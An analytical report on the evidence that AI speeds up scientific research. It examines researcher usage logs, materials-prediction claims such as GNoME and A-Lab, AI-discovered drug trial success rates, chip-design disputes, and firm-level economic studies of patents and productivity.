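Most of this evidence comes from outside industry. The 1,819 scientists OpenAI studied are all academics, as are 37% of METR's respondents, and Google surveyed scientists in general. The most detailed logs from an industrial laboratory are OpenAI's records of its own researchers, in *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). By mid-August 2026, the median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost a customer more than $600, and the heaviest tenth of users each exceeded $7,000 a day. Agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked.

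These figures measure research inputs rather than results. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full working day to the total. OpenAI also found that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record, but its computing power had grown too, so the increase may not be due to AI. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects research to progress more slowly than these figures grow. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), also covers how researchers divide their time and what they think of AI.

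There is much less evidence from laboratories that work with cells and chemicals. The Pistoia Alliance, an association of life-sciences companies, polled people at its European conference in London, which 300 industry leaders attended. The 69% in the headline of Buntz (2026), *Pistoia Alliance on why 69% of life sciences firms can't measure AI's impact*, is probably the share of respondents rather than of companies, since the poll was of individuals.

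When asked where AI brings the most benefit, 54% of respondents named the teams that write regulatory submissions and reports, and 21% named research analysis. Another 13% chose automating scientific workflows and experiments, 4% research leadership and 1% the wet lab, where people handle samples. The answers add up to 93%, which suggests that each person could choose only one. If so, the 1% means that hardly anyone thinks the wet lab benefits most, though respondents may still find AI useful there. Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance says that companies use AI in routine laboratory work, for example to check spectra for signs of impurities and to write code that converts data between instrument formats.

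The clearest benefits are in writing, probably because a company can time how long a regulatory report takes and compare it with last year's. A drug candidate may take a decade to succeed or fail, and by then nobody will know what the chemists would have found without AI. METR suggests that AI companies ask managers, or staff who study productivity, how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become, because these people may be less biased than the person doing the work. A manager in a drug company could compare several teams but would still have to guess what they would have done without AI.

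## AI systems that propose materials, drugs and chip designs

Specialised AI systems produce records that don't rely on people remembering how long a task took. A laboratory may announce how many crystals its model has predicted, or a company the date its drug entered trials or the share of its drugs that passed. These records are often accurate, but they have no comparison group, and counts don't separate good candidates from bad ones.

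### Three times the candidates, a fifth more results

Suppose an AI tool raises the number of candidate materials a laboratory tests each year from 100 to 300, but the share that prove useful falls from 10% to 4%. The laboratory can truthfully report that it tests three times as many candidates, but the number of useful materials it finds each year has risen by only 20%, from 10 to 12.

Whether research productivity has risen depends on what the tests cost. If each one costs $10,000 and nothing else costs much, the laboratory's spending per useful material has risen from $100,000 to $250,000. If tests are cheap and the chemists' time is the main expense, 12 useful materials from the same chemists is a real improvement. If the laboratory has only enough furnaces for 100 tests a year, it would find about four useful materials by testing 100 of the AI's 300 candidates at random, and all 12 if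 it could rank them perfectly.

Unlike the disowned MIT preprint, genuine records of materials discovery mostly stop at a prediction or a first synthesis.

### GNoME's predicted crystals

Google DeepMind announced the largest of these counts in November 2023. Its system, GNoME, generates candidates by swapping atoms in known crystals or by trying random arrangements of the atoms in a chemical formula. A graph neural network estimates which candidates will be stable. The researchers check the promising ones with density functional theory, a slower method based on quantum mechanics, and add the results to the network's training data for the next round.

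A compound counts as stable if it has less energy than any mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition. For example, a compound with an energy of −500 units per atom is stable by 20 units if the lowest-energy competing mixture on record has −480. If a new compound is later added to the database and allows a mixture with −510, the first compound no longer counts as stable, even though its own energy is still −500.

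In a presentation for Google DeepMind, Aykol (2024) listed 2.2 million GNoME structures that are stable compared with those in the Materials Project, a public database, but only a little over 400,000 new stable materials. Most of the 2.2 million no longer count as stable once GNoME's predictions are also compared with one another. The Financial Times, quoted in Human Progress' *Google DeepMind researchers use AI tool to find 2mn new materials*, reported the larger number and described it as more than 45 times the number of such substances found in the history of science, though it also said that nobody had yet made them.

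The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) welcomed the method in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* but found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of the predictions, they noted, contain scarce radioactive elements that hardly any manufacturer could use. They also objected to calling the predictions "materials", because a compound is normally called a material only if it has a use. A low calculated energy doesn't show that a compound conducts ions, survives in air or is cheap enough to sell.

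Google DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed out that chemists had already made hundreds of the predicted crystals. Aykol puts the number at 736, about 0.2% of the 400,000, but this isn't a success rate because nobody has tried to make most of the others. The matches suggest that GNoME can identify compounds that exist, but other chemists made these compounds independently, so the matches don't show that GNoME helped anyone find them. Aykol's other example is better evidence of such help. A research team used GNoME's predicted energies to guide experiments that produced new chlorides.

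### A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, to make predicted compounds. Software proposes a recipe based on published syntheses. Robots mix and heat the powders, and an instrument records how the product scatters X-rays. Machine-learning software then compares this pattern with the one expected for the target. If too little of the target has formed, A-Lab tries another recipe, using what it has learned about which reactions occur. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that A-Lab made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days.

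Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. Their main argument was about disorder. A predicted crystal might have iron and cobalt atoms in fixed, alternating positions, while in the real powder the two metals share those positions at random. Chemists may have known the disordered compound for decades. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leeman and colleagues thought about two thirds of A-Lab's compounds were probably known, disordered versions of the targets, and that most of the rest were already in the literature.

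Disorder is easy to miss because the additional lines that an ordered crystal gives in the X-ray pattern can be extremely faint. For iron and cobalt, which differ by a single electron, Di Gianluca and colleagues calculate that these lines would have at most 0.04% of the intensity of the strongest line. Software that tests only whether the pattern fits the predicted crystal can therefore report success when a different compound has formed.

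In their 2026 *Author Correction* to the A-Lab paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound they had mistakenly included in the training data. They also checked the X-ray patterns of the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. The success rate fell from 71% (41 of 58) to 63% (36 of 57).

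The correction doesn't settle the dispute, because Szymanski and colleagues still count partly disordered versions of a target as successes, while Leeman and colleagues consider them different materials. But the claim about speed has held up much better than the claim about discovery. A-Lab made about two of its targets a day without a chemist planning each attempt. No one has given the same list to chemists with ordinary furnaces, so the speed gain is unknown.

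*Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) says that AI now predicts materials far faster than anyone can make them, and that automated laboratories have not considerably changed the overall rate of discovery.

### How often predicted compounds form

Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to make 34 compounds that three large public databases listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, which is quick and cheap. Eight compounds formed in the predicted structure or another ordered arrangement of the same atoms, but three of the eight had been reported before. The group found three new materials by the strictest standard, which requires an ordered compound at a composition nobody had reported. The confidence interval for that success rate, three in 34, is roughly 3% to 23%.

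They compare this with earlier tests, including those by Gautier, Narayan, Prein and their colleagues. The success rates range from zero to almost perfect.

| Test | Targets tried | Made | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | Ordered compounds, not previously reported |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | Compounds in systems with none known |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | Six of the seven had been reported before |
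| A-Lab, corrected | 57 | 36 | New to the platform, partial disorder allowed |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | Ordered compounds, three of them known |

The choice of targets probably explains much of the difference. Gautier and colleagues worked within one family of compounds whose chemistry is well understood, and picked targets with a large margin of stability. Most of the targets from the public databases had smaller margins. Of the 31 Florida targets that appear in more than one database, 14 are listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

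Applying three simple checks first would have cut the Florida group's attempts from 34 to 11 without losing any successes. The checks were whether a target had a low predicted chance of disorder, was stable according to one particular database, and would hold together according to a calculation of its vibrations. Eight of the 11 targets that passed all three checks formed, and none of the other 23 did. But the group chose these checks after seeing the results, so the true success rate on new targets is likely to be lower than eight in 11.

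*Beyond Structure* (2026) cites a realisation rate of 2% for more than 50,000 compounds proposed in earlier computer surveys. That rate depends on how many of the compounds anyone has tried to make, so it can't be compared with the 24% of attempts that succeeded in Florida.

Searching the literature for earlier reports of a material matters as much as making it in the laboratory. Microsoft researchers used a generative model to design a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and their collaborators made a disordered form of it. Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that somebody had already made it in 1971. The Florida group did not discover that three of its products were already known until it searched the literature more thoroughly. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of robotic laboratories, recommends that every study state whether it is reporting a design, a synthesized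 compound, a measured property or a confirmed claim.

### What materials companies have shown

Investors have funded this work before the evidence is in. In July 2026 the British company CuspAI confirmed that it had raised $450 million at a valuation of $2.6 billion, and announced a programme with more than 45 partners, including Nvidia and Meta (Dina, 2026, *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*). The money and the partners show that other companies expect useful materials, but not that CuspAI has found any.

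*Material Discovery Bench*, from another company, Discovered Materials, compares seven language models working as agents. The models search for an electrical insulator that conducts heat well, which chipmakers need to stack memory on top of processors without overheating them. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of four new materials per run that passed the computer checks, while the other six averaged between 1.3 and 3.4. The company judged that one of GPT-5.6 Sol's materials had a plausible synthesis route and that none of the other models' materials did. It says it is trying to make the materials in its own laboratory.

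This early result comes from models that already have stronger successors, and a later model might learn to plan good synthesis routes. For now, it repeats the GNoME result on a small scale, because the number of candidate materials shrinks once researchers consider how to make them. Microsoft and PNNL got further toward a usable product than either project, with one new electrolyte and a set of prototype batteries.

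### Choosing a drug candidate faster

Drug records extend much further into development, because companies usually register their trials and announce when a drug advances or fails. A project normally begins with a target, usually a protein in the body that the drug is meant to act on. Chemists then make and test molecules until one is good enough to become a preclinical candidate, which goes through animal safety tests before any human trials.

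Insilico Medicine, a drug company listed in Hong Kong, has published the most figures for this stage. It took 12 to 18 months to reach each of 22 candidates, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Delphi Digital's *The AI-designed drug pipeline*, an investors' report, says the company made 60 to 200 molecules per programme. Conventional programmes often make thousands, so Insilico saved materials and chemists' time as well as months.

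The speed gain depends heavily on the comparison. BioSpace gives the usual time as two and a half to four years, while Delphi Digital gives 4.5 years. Insilico's record can therefore show a gain of 1.7 times, if an 18-month programme is compared with two and a half years, or 4.5 times, if a 12-month programme is compared with 4.5 years. The average also overstates Insilico's speed if it leaves out programmes the company abandoned before they produced a candidate. A fair comparison would need conventional programmes aimed at targets of similar difficulty.

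A large gain at this stage shortens the whole project much less. OpenAI puts the time from research to approval at 12 to 15 years, with a median of 8.3 years in clinical development. Suppose AI cuts the time to a candidate from 4.5 years to 13 months, the figure that Insilico's chief executive calls typical. A project that would have taken 13.5 years would then take just over ten, making it about 1.3 times as fast. Meanwhile, Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that industry-wide development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, because trials lasted longer and companies waited longer between them.

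Fast early research does not guarantee a successful drug. DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, is widely described as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Exscientia and its Japanese partner needed less than 12 months of exploratory research for it, and trials began in January 2020. The partner dropped it two years later because it had not met the study's criteria.

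### Clinical success rates

A drug has to pass through three phases of trials, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises using figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase I tests safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people, and about 70% of drugs move on. Phase II tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients, and about 33% of drugs move on. Phase III involves 300 to 3,000 patients, and 25% to 30% of drugs move on.

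Jayatunga and colleagues, most of them at the Boston Consulting Group, published the best-known count of AI-discovered drugs in 2024. They found 75 that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 that had completed Phase I by the end of 2023, 21 had succeeded, as *Redefining drug discovery* recounts. That is a success rate of 88%, compared with a historical average of 40–65%. In Phase II, where the sample was even smaller, the success rate was about 40%, close to the historical average.

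The newest comparison, from the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs clinical trials, sets AI-enabled drugs at small companies against other drugs at companies of similar size. This is fairer than using an average for the whole industry. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled drugs passed Phase I, which Roland calls a substantial advantage. They did about as well as the others in Phase II, and too few have been through Phase III to analyse. Roland argues that if AI were only helping weak drugs pass Phase I, more of them would fail in Phase II. The inference is reasonable, but Roland also describes the sample as relatively small, so a modest fall in the Phase II success rate could easily go unnoticed.

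A lasting improvement in Phase I would be worth having. The FDA's rough figures imply that about six of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through Phase III. If 88% rather than 70% passed Phase I and success rates in later phases stayed the same, about eight would get through, which is about a quarter more before rounding. The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline, since 88% is 2.2 times the bottom of Jayatunga and colleagues' historical range but only 1.26 times the FDA's 70%.

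*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets* (Haque and Sai-Palm), presented at a cancer conference in 2026, has a larger count of 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies. By December 2025, 60 of the drugs (51%) had completed Phase I and eight (7%) had completed Phase II, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). These percentages are not success rates, because many of the drugs entered trials recently and are still in them, and a drug can complete a phase without passing it.

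### Why AI drugs may look better than they are

Results from small samples can owe a lot to luck. For 21 successes out of 24, the confidence interval runs from about 69% to 96%, which includes the FDA's ordinary 70%. If four of ten drugs pass Phase II, the interval runs from 17% to 69%, which includes success rates far below the usual one and rates twice as high.

AI companies have also tended to choose easier targets. Roland says that most of the drugs in IQVIA's analysis were molecules designed with AI, typically against a target that biologists already knew. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who argue that most AI programmes work with established biology and with chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems. Suppose that, with or without AI, 80% of drugs against familiar targets pass Phase I and 50% of drugs against new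 targets do. If 90% of AI companies' drugs have familiar targets, 77% of their drugs will pass. If other companies split their drugs evenly between familiar and new targets, 65% will. The difference of 12 percentage points would come entirely from the choice of targets.

This may also explain why the advantage shows up in Phase I and disappears in Phase II. Software can help design a molecule that the body absorbs well and that doesn't attach to the wrong proteins, which makes it more likely to pass a safety test. But whether blocking the target helps patients depends on the target's role in the disease. BenevolentAI used AI to propose a target for eczema, and its drug passed the safety test in a trial of 91 adults but did not significantly reduce itching or inflammation.

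The label "AI-discovered" is used loosely, which can also change the measured success rates. Some companies use it when AI chose the target and designed the molecule, and others when AI helped with a single step. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that Jayatunga and colleagues' analysis mixes such cases and relies on company disclosures for many of its outcomes. If AI played a small part in 20 drugs, ten of which passed Phase I, the pass rate would be 50%. But if the companies advertised AI's role in eight of the successes and only four of the failures, a count based on press releases would give 67% (8 of 12). IQVIA tried to avoid this by including only drugs for which it had verified that AI was involved.

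"Success" is ambiguous too, because companies drop drugs for reasons that have little to do with the science. In 2025 Bristol Myers Squibb ended work on a drug from Exscientia as part of a cost-cutting programme. Recursion, an American AI drug company, abandoned a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain even though lesions had shrunk in 50% of patients on the high dose, compared with 28% on placebo. Other accounts describe that drug's efficacy as limited. Conversely, a small company with one drug and a lot of investors' money may continue to Phase II with a result that a large company would consider too weak. That would raise the small company's Phase I success rate without making the drug any better.

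### Rentosertib, and whether any AI drug has approval

Insilico's rentosertib is the strongest case, because the company says AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. The drug blocks a protein called TNIK to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico says it took under 30 months to get from choosing the target to Phase I.

In a Phase IIa trial in China, doctors randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial was mainly a safety check, but the doctors also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose, with a confidence interval from 10.9 to 185.9, and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. Each group had only about 18 patients, so the benefit could be large or barely noticeable. Seven patients stopped taking the drug because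 of liver problems, and only 67% of the high-dose group completed treatment, compared with 88% on placebo.

The trial randomised patients, so it can show whether rentosertib helps them, but not whether AI made Insilico's chemists more productive, because nobody randomly assigned research teams to look for a lung drug with or without AI. On 7 July 2026 Insilico registered a Phase III trial of about 320 patients, each treated for 52 weeks, with an estimated start at the end of August. Generate:Biomedicines, an American company, had already entered Phase III in December 2025 with an AI-engineered antibody for severe asthma.

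No AI-discovered drug had FDA approval as of 18 November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the FDA is due to decide on in early 2027. Its discoverer, Nimbus, used both physics-based simulations and machine learning, so people will disagree about whether an approval would be the first for an AI-discovered drug. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not given a drug to a patient by midyear.

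The lack of approvals is weak evidence against AI because too little time has passed. A drug that entered Phase I in 2021 and took the median 8.3 years would reach the market in 2029. The failures are also weak evidence, since most drugs fail. Stańczak and Niazi (2026) conclude in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* that AI has not yet reduced the rate at which drugs fail in trials.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

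Chip designs are much quicker to judge than drugs, because engineers can calculate most of what they want to know before they make anything. But experts have argued for years over whether Google's AlphaChip beats older software. AlphaChip arranges the large blocks of a chip, mostly memory, so that the wires between them are short and not too crowded. It places one block at a time and uses reinforcement learning to improve from a score for the finished layout. Engineers can also train it on earlier chips first. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* that it took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers, who needed months.

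In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng et al., 2023), Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tested the code that Google released. They found that it generally did worse than commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, added that Google had not released enough data for anyone to reproduce its comparison with human engineers.

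In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that the San Diego group had not trained AlphaChip on other chips first, had given it far less computing power and had stopped its training too early. They also objected that the test chips were out of date, and noted that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Some of these objections are strong, since a system designed to learn from past chips should do worse without that training. But outsiders can't repeat the original test on Google's own chips, which are secret. Nature, which had published the 2021 paper, investigated it and let it stand with an addendum.

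Google also cites its own use of the system. It says AlphaChip laid out 25 blocks of Trillium, a 2024 generation of its AI chips, with wires on average 6.2% shorter than in its engineers' layouts. This is good evidence that AlphaChip is useful to Google, but weaker evidence of the size of the gain, because engineers who are free to choose will tend to use AlphaChip on the blocks where it does better. Shorter wires are also only part of what makes a chip fast and cheap, and a comparison with engineers leaves open Kahng's question about other software.

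### AlphaEvolve's savings in Google's own systems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, offers a much clearer measurement. An engineer gives it a working program and an automatic way of scoring it. Gemini proposes changes to the code, a computer runs and scores each new version, and Gemini then works from the best ones. Because the scoring is automatic, AlphaEvolve can test thousands of bad candidates with little waste, whereas a materials laboratory uses furnace time on each one.

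One of the programs decides which machine in Google's data centres should run each job. Poor choices leave resources unused, for example when a machine has run out of memory but still has idle processors. AlphaEvolve found a better rule, which Google tested in a simulator on past workloads and then introduced across its data centres. Google reports that the new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources compared with the old one. Measurements after the change agreed with the simulation.

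AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. These figures are consistent if the calculation took up about 5% of the training time, because a 23% increase in speed saves about 19% of the time for that step, and 19% of 5% is roughly 1%. Treating the 23% as the gain for the whole run would overstate the benefit more than twentyfold.

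These computing gains raise research output only where computing is the bottleneck. In that case, a team that could run 1,000 experiments a month might now run 1,007. The saving in engineers' time is closer to a gain in research productivity. Google says optimising the Gemini calculation took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineers' work. That comparison is less certain than the 0.7%, because it relies on Google's estimate of how long its engineers would have needed. Google also chose which results to announce, so we can't tell from them how often AlphaEvolve worked on a problem in its data centres and found nothing better.

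## Comparisons across firms, patents and papers

Economists can collect the same records on hundreds or thousands of firms and check whether those that use more AI go on to have more products, patents or sales. This avoids relying on the successes that companies choose to announce, because the records include firms where AI achieved nothing. But the firms decided whether to use AI, and those that did were usually bigger and more inventive to begin with.

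### How to tell which firms use AI

Few companies publish how much their researchers use AI, so economists have to infer it, for example by counting AI patents. *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2026), which covers 30 years of AI innovation, reports that a firm's market value rises by an average of $71 million after an AI patent, and that firms with AI patents grow faster than firms with other kinds of innovation. But patent counts identify firms that invent AI tools and leave out those that only use them, such as a drug company that buys another firm's AI software and patents nothing related to it.

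Résumés and job adverts show which firms employ AI specialists, but those specialists may work on advertising or fraud detection rather than research. Surveys can measure AI use in research directly, provided the respondent knows about it. Software installation records show when a site acquired an AI product, but not whether its scientists used it.

### Companies that hired AI specialists

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, compared American listed companies outside the technology sector between 2010 and 2018. They searched 180 million job adverts for skills that tend to appear alongside machine learning, computer vision and language processing, then used the job histories of 535 million people to count the employees whose résumés mentioned the most closely related skills.

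Companies whose share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more than others' had 19.5% more growth in sales and 18.1% more in employment. They also gained about 23% more product patents and 13% more trademarks, which companies register when a new product is ready to sell. The patent result is fairly precise. The trademark result is weaker because its confidence interval includes zero once the comparison allows for differences such as size, age and location.

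The same companies did not become more efficient. Their sales per worker and number of patents on production processes hardly changed. The interval for sales per worker runs from about 3% lower to 6% higher. Babina and colleagues conclude that AI helped companies grow by launching products rather than by cutting costs.

The companies that invested in AI also spent more on research and development, so even the rise in product patents may not reflect higher research productivity. If a company's patents rise by 23% and its research budget by 20%, it gets only 2.5% more patents per dollar. Many of the AI workers may also have been building AI into products rather than using it for research. Caterpillar's uses of AI, for example, include computer vision for its machinery and data analysis for the machinery's operators. The data also end four years before ChatGPT was released.

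### When adopters were already ahead

Companies that adopt AI early tend to have been doing well already. The example below uses invented figures for yearly growth in research output at two groups of companies.

| | Before the AI tool | After the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that adopt it | 8% | 12% |
| Other companies | 3% | 5% |
| Gap | 5 points | 7 points |

The adopters were already growing five percentage points faster before they had the tool. If they would otherwise have kept that lead, the tool explains at most two of the seven points of growth in the last column. It may explain none if the adopters also hired more chemists that year. But if their lead came from a lucky run that was about to end, the tool could explain more than two points.

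Babina and colleagues found that companies were not growing unusually fast before they hired AI workers. Sales rose two to three years afterwards, about as long as one might expect a new product to take. This makes it much less likely that AI simply spread to companies that were already growing fast.

Comparing changes over time removes any difference between companies that stays constant, such as a better location or a stronger research tradition. It can also remove a steady difference in growth, if the data cover enough earlier years to measure it. It can't remove the effect of another change that came at the same time as AI, such as a new research director who hires AI specialists and doubles the number of projects.

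### What an instrument can repair

Economists try to deal with such cases by finding an instrument, which is something that affects how much AI a company uses but has no other effect on its output. Imagine two equally good chemical companies that have always recruited from different universities, one of which happens to be strong in AI. If companies that recruit there end up with two percentage points more AI staff and 6% more patents, each point of AI staff seems to add 3%. In general,

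estimated effect = difference in output ÷ difference in AI use

where both differences are between companies that the instrument favours and companies that it doesn't. The new research director no longer matters, because nobody expects her to turn up more often at companies that recruit from one university than at those that recruit from the other.

But the estimate depends on the instrument affecting the outcome only through AI staff. If the university also trains better chemists, and they account for two of the six percentage points, the true effect is 2% per point of AI staff, not 3%, and collecting more data would not reveal the error.

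Babina and colleagues used this kind of instrument. They identified universities that were strong in AI research before 2010, when few companies wanted AI graduates, and measured how many of each company's scientists and engineers had come from them. They controlled for links to universities that were strong in computer science generally or highly ranked overall, and showed that companies with links to the AI universities had not grown faster before 2010. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI workers raised sales by 32%, which supports the claim that AI investment made companies grow. For product patents, the interval in the fullest version of the analysis runs from a slight fall to more than a doubling, so it is weak evidence of how much AI added to their inventions.

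### Six answers from one German survey

Germany's national innovation survey for 2018 asked companies directly about AI. Using its responses, Rammer, Fernández and Czarnitzki (2022) found in *Artificial intelligence and industrial innovation* that 5.8% of firms used AI. They linked it to €16.1 billion in sales of products new to the world, about 18% of all such sales in Germany, and to €11.4 billion in cost savings.

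Rammer and colleagues warn that these amounts are not necessarily due to AI. For example, if a company used AI to develop a new lathe, the total includes the lathe's sales even if the company could have developed it just as well with older software. In a follow-up telephone survey, only 21% of the AI use that companies described was linked to research and development. The rest was mostly in products, production and administration.

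The same three economists then looked at total sales across 5,851 firms in *Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2023). Firms that used AI had 245 employees on average, compared with 84 for those that didn't, and half of them did research continuously, compared with 19% of non-users. The estimated gain from AI depends heavily on how one adjusts for these differences.

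| Comparison | Estimated gain from using AI |
|---|---|
| Firms with the same staff, capital and materials | 13.9% higher sales |
| Also the same industry, age, research activity and software spending | 5.5–5.7% higher sales |
| Same, with instruments | Sales more than triple |
| Same, with instruments and non-users reweighted to resemble users | 29–33% higher sales |
| Growth in sales over one year | 1.2 points faster |
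| Growth in sales over one year, with instruments | 4.4–6.2 points faster |

The first drop, from 13.9% to about 5.5%, is the part of the raw difference that came from the kind of firm that uses AI. The interval around the lower figure runs from roughly zero to 11%. Czarnitzki and colleagues call the tripling unintuitive and tried the other methods for that reason.

Some of the exaggeration probably comes from one of their instruments, which was whether a firm reported internal resistance to innovation. Reluctant staff were expected to hold back AI, but firms that reported resistance were 3.5 percentage points more likely to use it, perhaps because only firms that keep trying new things run into resistance. Such firms may well sell more for other reasons. If they sold just 1% more, an estimate based on this instrument alone would be too high by about 29 percentage points, because the formula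 divides the 1% by 0.035. The other two instruments, the spread of AI in the firm's industry and the firm's past spending on innovation, could also be linked to higher sales for other reasons. All three passed a standard test of whether they agree with one another, but they would also agree if they all picked out innovative firms.

The one-year growth figures look more believable, but they still include the lead that users had before adopting AI. Many of the firms had been using AI for years, so the figures compare users' growth with non-users' growth, like the last column of the invented example. Subtracting the earlier lead would require data on growth before adoption, which is missing.

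### Why patent counts mislead

Sales depend on many things besides research, so economists often count patents instead. But firms differ in how readily they file. Rammer and colleagues report that only 30% of the German firms that use AI rely on patents to protect their ideas. The others may keep a new process secret or try to reach the market first, so a patent count would understate their research output. Comparing each firm with its own past corrects for a constant tendency to file many or few patents, but not for a change in filing policy that coincides with adopting AI.

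AI may also make filing cheaper, since a language model can draft much of an application. Suppose a company makes 100 inventions a year and files for patents on the 40 that are worth more than the $15,000 an application costs. If AI cuts the cost to $10,000 and 52 inventions are now worth filing, applications rise by 30% with no increase in inventions. This can't explain the results of Babina and colleagues, whose data end before language models could draft applications, but it could distort any study of patents filed since about 2023.

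Patents can also rise because companies are following bad leads. Tranchero (2023), in *Finding Diamonds in the Rough*, studied how drug companies use genome-wide studies, which compare people with and without a disease and list the genes that differ. These lists are statistical predictions, not the output of an AI tool, but a company still has to decide which genes are worth funding, as it would with a long list of AI-generated candidates.

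Tranchero tracked patent applications on each gene-disease pair before and after a study reported a link. The comparison is unusually credible because academic researchers scan the whole genome and publish the results for everyone, so companies don't choose which genes turn up. Applications had not been rising before the link was reported, and afterwards they more than doubled.

The average study reported 14 new links, of which 12 were probably false, judging by later, more powerful studies. More than a third of the patent applications pursued false links, which did not lead to new drugs or highly cited patents. Companies still did far better than random choice, which would have put about 86% of their applications on false links. Companies that had already done research on a gene filed fewer applications and chose real links more often than those that had not. A simple patent count would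 therefore have made the companies with worse judgement look more productive.

### Firm-level studies from 2026

*AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) uses records of when companies installed AI products to compare changes in patenting at adopters and non-adopters, allowing for different adoption dates. Adopters went on to patent more, and other patents cited their new ones more often. This is some evidence that the increase wasn't just trivial filings, which should attract fewer citations. The new patents also contained more claims, the numbered statements of what a patent covers, but claims are easy to add when drafting takes little effort.

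A larger share of the new patents built on technology the company already had, though they were also more original by the usual citation-based measures. The gains were not concentrated in large companies, unlike those that Babina and colleagues found. One possible reason is that a small company can install a product more easily than it can hire a team of specialists. Acharya and colleagues date each patent by when the company applied for it and count only those later granted. Examiners often take years to decide, so the effect of the newest tools is slow to appear in such a count.

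Morse and Nain (2026) study companies whose innovations incorporate AI, using AI research at federal and university laboratories as an instrumental variable. These companies' output grew faster through both new products and new processes. The finding on processes differs from that of Babina and colleagues, possibly because Morse and Nain measure AI in a company's innovations rather than in its workforce.

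The effects are much harder to see across whole companies. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. For the European firms studied in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), Gizchina's *AI is affecting productivity and jobs in Europe* (2026) reports a 4% gain in output per worker, with larger gains at larger firms. These results may not conflict, since an executive could easily miss a 4% gain.

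Neither result is much evidence of AI's effect on research. If scientists and engineers are 4% of a company's staff and AI lets each of them do 25% more, the company as a whole does 1% more work, and the new products may be years from sale. The executives also estimated the effect themselves, and those in the survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

None of these studies isolates what a company's researchers produce with a language model. The closest is Chen and Stratton's study of coding agents, which found no significant rise in finished software. *The effects of generative AI on productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship*, an OECD review, lists the long-term effects on businesses as a gap in the research. The gap exists partly because a patent or product can take longer to appear than these tools have existed.

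### Forty-one million papers

Academic science has much fuller records. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, later published in Nature), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, based on their titles and abstracts, and it found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the period predates chatbots, so "AI" here largely means older methods such as neural networks trained to classify images.

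Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. AI users who went on to lead research did so 1.37 years sooner. Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) reports that physicists who used AI received an average of 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for those who didn't.

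Part of the threefold gap arises because anyone who has ever published a paper that used AI counts as an AI user, so people who write more papers have more chances to qualify. Suppose that half of all scientists write five papers in their careers and half write 50, and that 0.75% of papers, chosen at random, use AI. Then 3.7% of the first group and 31% of the second will count as AI users. The users will have published 1.9 times as many papers as the non-users, even though AI had no effect on anyone's output.

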